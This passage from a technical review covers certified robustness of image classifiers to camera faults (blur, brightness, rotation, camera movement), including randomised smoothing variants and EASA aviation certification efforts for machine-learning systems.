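The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the 600 traffic sign queries, and the network may be robust in all of those cases, so the zeros for traffic signs do not establish total failure. Durand and colleagues' breakdown by movement marks timeouts for other networks but not for this one, so it does not show which movements the 178 belong to. For a wider object network under yaw of up to 5 degrees, the breakdown shows proofs for 6 pictures and timeouts for 50, so that network might be robust on 56% or more.

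The remaining queries do not necessarily show failures either, because the verifier may have found a counterexample inside the bands that no camera angle produces. In an experiment by Batten and colleagues on 50 digits slanted by up to 20%, looser bounds gave 10 proofs and 40 counterexamples, while tighter bounds on the same network gave 13 proofs and 37 counterexamples. At least three of the original 40 counterexamples therefore existed only because the bounds were loose.

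The tolerance of 0.01 also widens every band. Even if a movement leaves a pixel unchanged, the pixel's lines lie at least 0.01 above and below its value, so the network must also withstand worst-case noise of that size. A network that fails under such noise cannot be proved robust to any movement, however small. This could explain why the traffic-sign network scored zero for all six movements, especially since earlier work had found that networks of this kind are not robust to small pixel changes.

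As with blur, splitting a wide range tightens the bounds. Batten and colleagues divided a picture rotation of up to 30 degrees into ten pieces and obtained proofs for 92.9% of the digits, on a different network. Each piece needs a separate verifier run, and splitting doesn't remove the 0.01 tolerance. To confirm a failure, a tester can generate the picture at the angle in the counterexample and run the network on it. If the answer is still correct, the tester can try nearby angles.

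### The runway classifier

The runway classifier is a small network that helps the pilot decide whether to continue the approach or go around. Durand and colleagues trained it on 32 by 32 pixel versions of pictures from LARD, a collection of runway views from approaching aircraft. They obtained proofs for only 16% of the test pictures under camera movements of up to 10 cm, and for 1% under rotations of up to 1 degree.

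The classifier makes many errors even when the camera has not moved. It was right on 594 of 656 test pictures, or 91%. Of the 197 pictures in which it reported a runway, the researchers had labeled 36 as having no visible runway. They labeled a runway visible if it covered more than 25 pixels and not visible if it covered less than one, and they left out the borderline cases in between. Because the labels depend only on size, the test doesn't measure whether the classifier can tell when fog hides a runway.

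The proofs used only pictures that the classifier got right, so certified accuracy for the 10 cm movements would be roughly 14%.

The 16% is surprisingly low for such a small movement. On a typical three-degree descent, an aircraft one kilometre from touchdown is about 52 metres above the ground. Raising its camera by 10 cm moves a pixel 16 rows from the centre by 0.03 rows. The pixel's value then changes by less than 0.01, unless neighbouring rows differ by more than a third of the full brightness range. If Durand and colleagues used realistic heights and the same tolerance as in their other tests, the tolerance made up most of the bands' width. The 16% would then reflect the classifier's sensitivity to worst-case noise more than to a displaced camera.

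A rotation of one degree changes the picture much more, so the 1% is better evidence of a problem with camera movement. But it doesn't mean that the classifier fails on 99% of pictures. The researchers trained it partly on pictures they had rotated by up to 10 degrees, shifted and distorted in perspective, which may well have taught it to handle a one-degree rotation in most cases. Testing it on each picture at 100 angles between 0 and 1 degree would show how often it fails and take very little computing. Durand and colleagues suggest robust training as the next step.

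### Flat ground, a known lens and invented borders

The proofs about displacement assume that everything in the picture lies on one flat surface. This is reasonable for runway markings but not for a control tower or a street. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving a camera sideways by 10 cm shifts a sign 50 metres away by 2 pixels and a lamp post 5 metres away by 20, so the post may now hide part of the sign. A homography computed for the sign's surface cannot reproduce the post's larger shift or the change in what it hides. The proofs about rotation do not need the assumption, because rotation alone does not change which objects hide others.

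The method also assumes that software has already removed the lens distortion exactly. When the camera rotates, light from the runway passes through a different part of the lens, so any error in the correction slightly changes the runway's shape in the image. The proof doesn't cover that change.

A turned camera also sees a strip of the scene at one edge that the original photograph doesn't contain. Durand and colleagues filled this gap with black, as is usual in such tests, and compared this with other fillings on the object pictures. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, they had proofs for 34% with black borders and 42% when they mirrored the picture at its edge. On traffic signs, mirrored borders didn't change the results. Some of the apparent sensitivity to camera movement can therefore come from the black strip, which no camera would record. A tester could avoid the strip by starting with a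 wider photograph, turning the view mathematically and then cropping it.

### Using a 3D model of the scene

With a detailed 3D model of the surroundings, a program can calculate the view from any camera position, so the scene need not be flat and no borders have to be invented. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) used such a model in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*. (They are not the Hu and colleagues who measured the limits of human vision.) They simulated a room three metres square with one of 20 objects on a table, and recorded it as a cloud of coloured points 2.5 mm apart.

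Their guarantee is statistical and applies to a smoothed classifier, which here pools a network's predictions over 1,000 views from slightly displaced cameras. With 99% confidence for each picture, certified accuracy on 120 test views was 81.7% for movements of up to 10 cm towards or away from the object. The larger of their two networks reached 96.7% for yaw of up to 2.5 degrees in either direction and 70.8% for sideways movements of up to 5 cm.

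These figures are far higher than the runway classifier's, but they don't show that the networks themselves are more robust. Hu and colleagues trained the networks on displaced views, and their guarantee covers the answer pooled from several views rather than the answer to a single picture. To use such a classifier, a robot would have to shake its camera before every decision or generate the extra views from a 3D model of its surroundings.

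They tried the shaking on a real robot arm, with ten views per decision and no guarantees. They tested 114 camera positions and counted a position as correct only if the answer held under ten small displacements. Pooling the views improved accuracy by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points (at most four positions), depending on the direction of movement.

*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to shake the camera. The method calculates views at closely spaced camera positions in advance and adds random noise to the pixels of each view. The positions are close enough that, anywhere between two neighbouring ones, every pixel takes its value from one of the two views. If the smoothed classifier tolerates a pixel change as large as the difference between neighbouring views, the guarantee also covers every position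 between them.

For movements of up to 1 cm, this took about 3,500 calculated views instead of 10,000. Certified accuracy was 39.2%, compared with 49.1% for camera shaking with the same basic networks. The "approximately 80% certified accuracy" in the abstract is the ratio of these two figures. In the earlier paper, camera shaking had reached 81.7% at ten times the distance, probably because those networks had trained on displaced views rather than noisy pixels.

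A 3D model can also support full proofs. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) calculates linear bounds for each pixel from a dense point cloud and passes them to an ordinary verifier. It used the same simulated rooms and, for small movements, needed less computing than smoothing. Durand and colleagues' proofs of robustness to camera movement came later, but their method needs only a photograph and a few numbers about the camera and the surface.

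The need for a 3D model is the main obstacle to using the other methods on roads. A carmaker would need a model of every street, including parked cars and pedestrians. Hu and colleagues acknowledge having no outdoor dataset to test on. A version of the 2023 method needs only the points visible from one camera position, which a depth camera can supply, but it requires about 5,900 views and an extra assumption about the shape of the scene. Airports are easier, because surveyors could map the runway and the buildings around it once and update the model when something changes.

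## Transformation-specific smoothing: statistical guarantees for large models

Nearly all the proofs for brightness, blur and camera movement were for images of about 32 by 32 pixels, because a verifier has to trace the arithmetic of the whole network. Randomised smoothing only needs to run the network on many randomly altered copies of an image, and it returns the most common prediction. If the majority is large enough, a formula gives a range of image changes within which that prediction cannot change. This works for ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and for networks of any size. But the guarantee is statistical, and it applies to the most common prediction rather than to the network's prediction for a single image.

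### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard version, which adds independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Suppose the network gives its most common answer on at least a share p of all such copies. The majority then stays the same for every change to the image with an L2 size below

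R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. This form makes the cautious assumption that all the other votes go to a single rival class. If σ is 0.5 and the network wins 90% of the votes, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. With 99% of the votes, R is 1.16.

The formula works because a change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can switch. In the example, the winner's share starts at 90% and can fall at worst to 75% for a change of size 0.3 and to 50% for a change of 0.64.

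Networks usually handle such heavy noise badly, so the vote tends to be inaccurate unless the network has trained on noisy images, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains. Even with that training, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet model for changes of up to 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and classified only 67% of clean images correctly.

An L2 radius of this size is almost useless for camera faults. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a uniform brightness shift of b has an L2 size of 388b. A radius of 0.64 therefore covers a shift of less than 0.002, under half of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

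### Random draws in the fault's parameter

*TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing), by Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), randomly varies the fault's parameter instead of the pixels. The group includes all three researchers who wrote the survey of verification methods cited in the first section.

Their clearest example is Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, weighted by a bell curve. The variance of the curve sets the strength. Blurring with variance a and then with variance b gives the same picture as blurring once with variance a + b. The guarantee follows in four steps:

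1. Blur many copies of the photograph by random variances ε, and let the network vote on them.
2. Suppose the camera has already blurred the image by a variance a. The voting model adds its own random blur to that image, so the network receives copies with a total blur of a + ε.
3. The vote on the faulty image is therefore a vote on the original photograph with every random draw increased by a.
4. The original and increased draws overlap, which limits how many votes can switch.

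Only one number varies, so the size of the picture drops out of the calculation. Li and colleagues got the widest guarantees by drawing ε from an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most likely and large ones increasingly rare. If its mean is m, the majority cannot switch as long as

a < m·ln(1 / (2(1 − p))).

With a mean of 10 and 98% of the votes, the guarantee covers every variance up to 32. Extending it to a variance of 36, which corresponds to a bell curve with a standard deviation of six pixels, requires 98.6% of the votes.

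Two brightness shifts in a row also equal a single shift by their sum, so the formula of Cohen and colleagues applies directly, with the shift in place of the L2 size. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4, the winning class needs 84% of the votes to guarantee the prediction for shifts of up to 0.4. A shift of 0.4 has an L2 size of 155, far beyond what smoothing with pixel noise can guarantee.

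Contrast factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Two successive changes in contrast and brightness are equivalent to a single change of the same kind, although the first contrast factor rescales the second shift, which complicates the calculation. In TSS, contrast multiplies the pixel value itself, whereas the Airbus study scaled the distance from a mean. The TSS version is therefore also a simple model of wrong exposure. A range of ±40% covers exposure times from 0.6 to 1.4 times the correct length if no pixel saturates and the camera's output is proportional to the light.

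Saturation would break the method, which relies on two successive brightness shifts being equivalent to a single shift. If a pixel of 0.8 rises by 0.4, a camera records 1, and lowering that by 0.4 gives 0.6 instead of the original 0.8. Li and colleagues allow pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, so their guarantees, like the widest brightness proofs for the Airbus classifier, do not cover images with saturated areas.

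Motion blur doesn't compose either, because two even smears applied one after the other produce an uneven one that is strongest in the middle. The simple form of TSS therefore suits a lens slightly out of focus better than the camera motion covered by the proofs with adjustable kernels.

### Why rotation needs a detour

Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees. Each rotation averages neighbouring pixels, so two rotations blur the image more than one. A vote over random rotations of an already rotated image is therefore not equivalent to a vote over random rotations of the original.

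For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues return to adding noise to pixels. They rotate the photograph to many closely spaced angles and take a vote over noisy copies at each one, which gives an L2 radius for each angle. They then calculate the maximum L2 distance between a picture at any angle in between and the nearest sampled picture. If that distance is always smaller than the radius, the guarantee covers the whole range. The method for camera movement that adds noise to views from a 3D model works the same way.

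The distance calculation compares pictures at a second, finer set of angles and adds a margin for the angles in between. It doesn't involve the network, so it takes little compute. For CIFAR-10, the researchers took votes at 556 angles and compared pictures at 200 finer angles in each gap. With a single set of angles, they would have needed votes at about 111,000 angles for the same precision.

### Certified accuracy

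Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset. They allowed a 0.1% chance of error for each guarantee and used 100,000 copies per image for every change in the table except rotation. For comparison, ordinary networks of the same design correctly classified 88.6% of the clean CIFAR-10 images and 74.4% of the clean ImageNet images.

| Change | CIFAR-10 range | Certified accuracy | ImageNet range | Certified accuracy |
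|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | variance up to 16 | 63.6% | variance up to 36 | 51.6% |
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 87.0% | ±0.4 | 70.0% |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40%, ±0.4 | 82.4% | ±40%, ±0.4 | 61.4% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 63.6% | ±30° | 30.4% |

For rotations over the same range on CIFAR-10, the verifier-based tool of Mohapatra and colleagues reached at most 49.4%. No earlier method had given useful guarantees against worst-case changes of this kind on full-size ImageNet images.

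The certified accuracy for brightness changes has little room for improvement. When the researchers searched for the most harmful shift, the voting model classified 70.4% of the ImageNet pictures correctly, only 0.4 points above its certified accuracy. The same search reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 18.4%, but that network had not been trained on such changes, so the comparison does not separate the effect of voting from the effect of training.

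Protecting against blur reduces clean accuracy more. The voting model for blur classified only 59.2% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, 15 percentage points below the ordinary network, because it blurs every picture before classifying it. Drawing the blur strength from a distribution with a mean of 20 instead of 10 lowered clean accuracy to 53.2% and certified accuracy to 48.4%.

A guarantee for listed faults is also a poor predictor of performance on others. Li and colleagues tested their TSS model, trained on ImageNet for combined blur, shifts, brightness and contrast, on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. It classified 21.9% of the images correctly, compared with 25.7% for a model trained with AugMix. But the TSS model had a certified accuracy of 32.8% for the combined change and the AugMix model had zero, so a manufacturer would choose a different model depending on whether it relied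 on the benchmark or the certificates.

### Later versions

TSS needs a separate derivation for each kind of change. Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *General Lipschitz*, replaced the derivations with a numerical procedure that calculates how fast the vote can shift as the fault's parameters change. It works for any change that composes with itself, including combinations and gamma correction, a brightness curve that image processors apply. They compared the two methods on ImageNet:

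| Change | Range | General Lipschitz | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 69% | 68% |
| Gaussian blur | strength 1 to 4 | 59% | 59% |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40%, ±0.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Shifted picture | up to 56 pixels each way | 49% | 28% |
| Brightness and shifted picture | ±0.2, up to 56 pixels each way | 46% | 2% |

The new method hardly improves on the old one for single faults of light and focus. Differences in training or in the number of copies may explain much of its seemingly large gain for shifted pictures, since Li and colleagues had already reported 50.0% for shifts of up to 100 pixels, which is farther than any shift in this comparison. Combinations of faults remain hard to certify. General Lipschitz certified 6% of the pictures when changes in contrast and brightness were combined with a shift of up to 15 pixels. Its numerical steps also introduce small errors,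 which Korzh and colleagues found to be insignificant with enough samples.

Recent work tries to avoid specifying the fault at all. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) find the 500 images most similar to the one under test and shape the noise to follow the directions in which those images differ. In a smile-recognition task, certified accuracy at a noise setting of 0.5 was 92%, compared with 45% for ordinary pixel noise.

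These two percentages belong to different guarantees, though. The new method scales the noise to the variation among similar images and adds none in most directions, so the same setting produces a different amount of noise and permits a different set of changes. Those changes extend in at most 500 directions, which come from differences between photographs of faces. The guarantee covers a blurred lens only to the extent that the similar photographs differ in blur. For a known camera fault, TSS gives the more useful guarantee because it expresses the range in the fault's own units.

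*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) classifies radar images by a vote over computer-generated views of the target. It reports better accuracy under attack than smoothing with pixel noise, but requires more computation.

### The price of a vote

To rely on such a guarantee, a manufacturer has to build the vote into the product. With 100 copies per frame and 30 frames a second, the network would run 3,000 times a second. Issuing the guarantees takes far more runs, but engineers can do that in advance on test images. Li and colleagues needed roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds for each ImageNet picture. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes smoothing as the state of the art in robustness certificates because it scales to large networks, but lists the need for tens or hundreds of thousands of copies as a challenge.

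The guarantee concerns the majority over an unlimited number of copies, so it is also weaker when the car uses only a small number. Suppose the correct answer gets 90% of the votes on a clean image and the brightness draws have a standard deviation of 0.4. The formula guarantees a majority for shifts of up to 0.51, but near that limit the majority may be so small that a vote of 100 copies goes wrong almost half the time. At a shift of 0.41, the guaranteed share is 60%, and with that share 100 copies would still fail to produce a majority about 3% of the time. An applicant for certification would have to state the range of shifts covered with the number of copies the product uses.

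The 0.1% error probability is a smaller problem. It is the chance that the random copies made the network's share of the votes look larger than it is, so the tester wrongly issued a guarantee. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, consider probabilistic guarantees less desirable for tasks such as driving, where a wrong one could be fatal. But when all the copies agree, cutting the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes only three times as many copies. The mismatch between a formula for blur and a real lens is probably a much larger source of error, and extra copies don't reduce it.

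### Estimating failures without a vote

In *CC-Cert*, Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) keep the original network and ask how often it fails when a fault's severity is random. This failure rate is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, provided the random severities match those in service. The method also adds no computing in the car. But it does not rule out failure at a rare severity, and the researchers leave the worst case to future work.

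Their method uses the network's scores as well as its answers. Let d be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities on the clean image, and let Z be the largest change that the fault causes in any class's probability. As long as Z is smaller than d, the answer cannot change. If the network gives "pedestrian" 0.9 and "cyclist" 0.1, for example, d is 0.4. For any positive number t, a standard inequality then limits the probability of a failure:

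P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td),

where E means the average over all random faults. The true average is unknown, so Pautov and colleagues estimate it from 30 batches of 200 random faults. They choose the t that gives the lowest limit in each batch, take the highest of the 30 results and add a small margin.

With an ordinary network and brightness changes of up to 40% on CIFAR-10, they reported a failure probability below one in 10,000 for 55.2% of the pictures and below one in ten billion for 47.8%. By comparison, 58.4% of the pictures passed a simple sampled test at all 20 strengths.

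Testing 6,000 random faults cannot support a limit of one in ten billion without a strong assumption. Suppose a network fails badly on one blur in 100,000 and barely reacts to the rest. The 6,000 draws would miss the failure 94% of the time. Every Z in the sample would then be well below d, and a large t would make the estimated limit almost zero, although the true failure rate is 100,000 times higher than one in ten billion. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that e^(tZ) varies by about as much as its average. In the example it varies several hundred times as much, and the theorem would require about ten million draws per batch.

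The published results contain a sign of this problem. For combined changes in scale and brightness, the method certified 10.4% of the CIFAR-10 pictures at the one-in-ten-billion level, but only 10.2% passed the sampled test. If both figures refer to the same 500 pictures, at least one certified picture failed at a severity the researchers had tried. Counting failures is safer because it requires no assumption about Z. If none of the 6,000 draws fails, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 2,000. Researchers still use the certification method, for instance to assess compressed networks in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026).

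### Weather as a direction in a generative model

All these methods need a program that applies the fault at a chosen severity, but there is no simple formula for how rain changes a picture of a street. GCERT, a tool by Yuan and colleagues, learns the effect from photographs. It trains a generative model, a network that turns lists of numbers into pictures, so that moving the numbers steadily in one direction changes one property, such as the amount of rain. The pictures from dry to rainy then lie along a line, which an ordinary verifier can follow through the generative model and the network under test. For a network that steers a car from dashcam pictures of 256 by 128 pixels, GCERT proved that the steering decision stayed the same for 97.5% of the pictures in light rain and 70.9% in heavy rain, and for 96.2% in light fog and 61.7% in heavy fog. These are proofs rather than statistical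 guarantees, but they depend on a new assumption, that the generated pictures show what rain does to a real camera image. The tool cannot cover effects missing from the generative model's training pictures, and its "heavy" rain is a setting of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no equivalent in millimetres per hour. An applicant would have to compare the generated pictures with photographs taken in measured rain before a regulator could interpret the 70.9% figure for heavy rain.

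## What aviation regulators ask for: EASA, Collins Aerospace and the coming standards

Before a new aircraft system enters service, its maker has to convince a regulator that the system is safe. The maker therefore has to justify its choice of faults, severities and images in advance, whereas Tesla is explaining its choices to NHTSA after nine crashes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States have decades of experience with software that engineers write line by line, but they are still working out what evidence to require for a model trained on photographs.

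### How software gets onto an aircraft

Certification starts from the consequences of a failure. For large passenger aircraft, engineers must show that a failure capable of destroying the aircraft will occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot show this, because it would require about three billion hours without a failure. Regulators therefore judge software mainly by how its makers developed and checked it. The usual standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that cannot affect safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and level D software must meet 26.

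Engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement and test the program against every requirement with normal and abnormal inputs. At the higher levels, they also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. Suppose a program sounds a horn if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The tests must include cases where the horn sounds and cases where it doesn't. If no test runs some part of the program, either a requirement is missing or the program contains a function nobody asked for.

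*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) explains why code coverage and requirements tracing don't work for neural networks. Cofer works for Collins Aerospace, a large maker of aircraft electronics. A network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so processing a single photograph can run nearly all of it. Full coverage is therefore easy to reach and doesn't reveal unintended behaviour. Requirements can't be traced to individual weights either, because no single weight implements a particular requirement. How to show that training hasn't introduced unintended behaviour remains an open question.

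A proof of local robustness answers part of that question, and aviation regulators already accept proofs in principle. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants replace some tests of ordinary software with mathematical proofs. The difficulty is that proofs about learned models cover little of the models' behaviour.

### What EASA wants to know about degraded images

EASA calls its answer learning assurance. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the process, which EASA developed with the Swiss company Daedalean:

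1. Derive the model's requirements from those of the whole system.
2. Collect and label data that match the requirements.
3. Choose the type of network and the measures of success, then train the model.
4. Evaluate the trained model on separate test data.
5. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. Check that the converted model still has the required properties.
7. Check independently that the data were complete and that the team used them correctly.

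Evidence about camera faults belongs mainly in steps 4 and 6. A proof about the network on the developer's workstation is not enough, because the conversion in step 5 may round or compress the weights.

EASA set out its expectations in March 2024 in the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a human, and Level 2 systems work with a human as a team. The paper's examples include a camera system for landing guidance and an automatic taxiing system. EASA lists "ensuring robustness and absence of 'unintended behaviour'" among the main challenges. It states that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", although the agency can refer to it when agreeing conditions with an individual applicant.

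The concept paper separates stability from robustness. According to Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, the final report of a research project for EASA (2024), stability concerns regular inputs and robustness concerns adverse ones. Adverse inputs include edge cases, outliers, images unlike the training data and deliberate attacks. The project's robustness task was to check that a model's performance is "stable despite corrupted or naturally noisy data". Cofer gives similar definitions from the draft of an industry standard, to which the last column adds examples for a runway camera:

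| Property | Inputs it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Within the operational design domain, but between the training examples | A clear picture of an unfamiliar runway |
| Stability | Small disturbances around known examples | The slight blur of a normal flight |
| Robustness | Near the boundary of the operational design domain | The worst blur that vibration can cause |

The terms can mislead an applicant. Under these definitions, a robustness certificate for very small changes would mostly count as evidence of stability, while ISO/IEC uses "robustness" for both regular and adverse inputs. A company could prove that its model tolerates every pixel change of up to 0.01 and still have no evidence about how it handles the strongest blur or glare.

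EASA also distinguishes between the training method, the trained model and the converted model. A training method is unstable if, for example, leaving out a few training images produces a very different model. This instability can't be detected by certifying a finished network, because the certificate applies to one fixed set of weights.

EASA's next step is to turn its guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The public had three months to comment, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In Halldale's *Navigating the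 Runway*, EASA explains that the first proposal classifies AI systems by their authority and their effect on safety, and that the second will connect this general framework to existing aviation rules. That connection matters to makers of runway cameras because the existing rules govern the approval of the aircraft that carry the cameras.

### ForMuLA: proofs about worn bearings

EASA and Collins Aerospace tested the use of proofs in ForMuLA, a joint project that ended in April 2023. The project's model estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment from a series of sensor readings. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong answer is less immediately dangerous than a missed obstacle during taxiing.

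Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, who include Cofer, translated the requirements into mathematical properties. The estimator returns a number instead of a class, so stability needs a tolerance. If f(x) is the estimate for the readings x, a stability property can take the form

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ in S(x),

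where S(x) contains the permitted disturbed readings. Suppose the estimate is 200 hours, ε is 20 hours and one vibration reading may be wrong by up to 10%. A proof then guarantees that no such error moves the estimate outside the range from 180 to 220 hours.

Collins also published a version of the problem for the annual verification competition. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, offer it as a way to measure how well existing verifiers cope with such a model. It has three kinds of property:

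- Stability (which the competition calls robustness): between 2 and 16 readings may each change by a set amount, from 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: when readings shift by 5% to 20% in one direction, the estimate must move the expected way. More wear must not lead to a longer predicted life, for example.
- If-then rules: when the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

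The sensor faults are therefore modelled as separate limits on how far each reading can change, much like a norm-bounded perturbation. This suits independent errors in a few readings but fits drift less well. A drifting sensor would shift a whole series of readings together, while separate limits also allow zigzag patterns that drift would not produce.

A verifier cannot easily check such properties for all possible readings at once. Kirov and colleagues therefore replaced each general requirement with many local ones, each around one example from the test data. They combined calculated bounds, which can prove a property, with simulations that search for counterexamples. They left for later work how closely the local properties approximate the general requirement. Like a proof about one photograph, the bearing proofs do not show that the requirement holds in general.

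EASA concluded from ForMuLA that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its certification objectives. The public benchmark illustrates such an assessment. In the 2026 competition, seven verifiers settled all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples, according to Ladner and colleagues. Engineers can use the counterexamples to identify which sensor errors they need to rule out or detect. The estimator may still be fit for use, because the queries include very large sensor errors.

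These networks have at most 262,000 parameters and 800 inputs. In its summary, EASA names scaling as the main challenge and calls for more research on models with many inputs. The other aviation study of this kind, by Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) at Airbus, also concerned predictive maintenance, which suggests that the first uses of proofs in aviation are for small models that work on the ground.

### What carries over to a camera

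The output tolerance applies directly to a model that estimates the runway's position, because that model returns numbers too. A property can limit how many pixels the estimated position may move when the image is blurred.

Monotonicity could be even more useful for a monitor that detects bad images, because its alarm score should never fall as haze thickens. A verifier can check this by taking two copies of the monitor, giving them the same photograph at different haze densities, and searching for any pair of densities where the thicker haze gets the lower score. The new specification language in the 2026 competition can express properties that use the same network twice, and one benchmark there checks monotonicity in a collision-avoidance network. Nobody seems to have published a monotonicity proof for a camera monitor.

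Faults are harder to describe for a camera than for a vibration sensor. A camera fault usually changes thousands of pixels in a coordinated way, so the verifier needs a formula for the fault, as in the proofs for the two runway classifiers. The permitted range is also harder to justify. An engineer can derive a limit such as 10% from the accuracy stated on a vibration sensor's data sheet, but a camera's data sheet doesn't state how much blur the camera will suffer on a particular aircraft.

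### What MLEAP found about robustness tests

ForMuLA contributed to MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a two-year project in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis looked for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives. EASA chose three examples: transcribing air traffic control speech, helping drones avoid collisions, and finding aircraft damage in photographs.

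Belkacem and colleagues compared three families of methods. Empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement, statistical methods measure performance on test data, and formal methods are proofs. The table shows some of the ratings.

| Task | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the trained model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in rare cases | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible together with statistical methods |
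| Large models and inputs | Needs human intervention | Possible through sampling | Possible, but only locally |

Proofs get a lower rating for rare cases because someone has to supply the image that a verifier starts from. Given a photograph of a flooded taxiway, the verifier can check every brightness of it, but it cannot detect that the test set has no such photographs.

Belkacem and colleagues recommend combining methods and suggest that empirical methods alone may be enough only for applications of low criticality. They present the ratings in their table as an assessment made in advance, so the ratings are informed judgement rather than a measured comparison. They did apply methods to the aviation examples and concluded that applicants can meet EASA's stability and robustness requirements in practice, but this conclusion does not set a pass mark. Their target for the damage detector was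 95% accuracy, and they point out that someone still has to check how the errors in the other 5% are distributed. Inspectors can plan for a detector that misses mostly small dents, but the same 95% is much less acceptable if the detector misses everything photographed in low light.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition gives the most current picture of the tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. That average combines very different problems, as these four benchmarks show:

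| Benchmark | Parameters | Free inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Bearing life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generated pictures of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the photograph benchmark and left out queries that a simpler method could prove, so the 80% success rate on it is not typical. Even so, the verifier did better on the generated pictures, although some of the networks in those tests are much larger. Each query there has only five inputs: the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. This agrees with the motion blur results, where the number of free inputs mattered more than the size of the network.

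The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters and takes full-size photographs as input, each made up of 150,528 numbers. Its benchmark has only 18 queries, some of which change a single pixel, so its inclusion doesn't show that verifiers can prove much about it.

Ladner and colleagues also report results for certified training on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The better of two networks classified 41.9% of clean pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 28.4% for pixel changes of up to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Such a network is far from usable on an aircraft, even though the verifier can prove a good deal about it.

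Only a few of the competition's benchmarks include semantic perturbations. One shears handwritten digits, using a generative model that has learned the effect of shearing. Another includes reused queries about smooth brightness variations. MetaRoom, from the group that certified models against camera motion in simulated rooms, covers camera movement, but its examples of the permitted ranges are a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that rotation shifts the picture by 0.004 pixels. Its queries also give every pixel its own range instead of linking the pixels to the camera's angle. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe covers motion blur or dirt on the lens. A high score in this competition is therefore weak evidence of how well a verifier handles real camera faults.

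A regulator would also need to trust the verifier. Aviation has rules for qualifying software tools whose mistakes could hide an error in a product. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN had one result marked as incorrect or missing its counterexample, and another leading verifier had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its makers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A good record on one set of queries is useful evidence, but tool qualification normally requires a documented development process. If a verifier instead output a proof that a small, separate program could check, only that program would need qualification. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

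### An unfinished standard and the American approach

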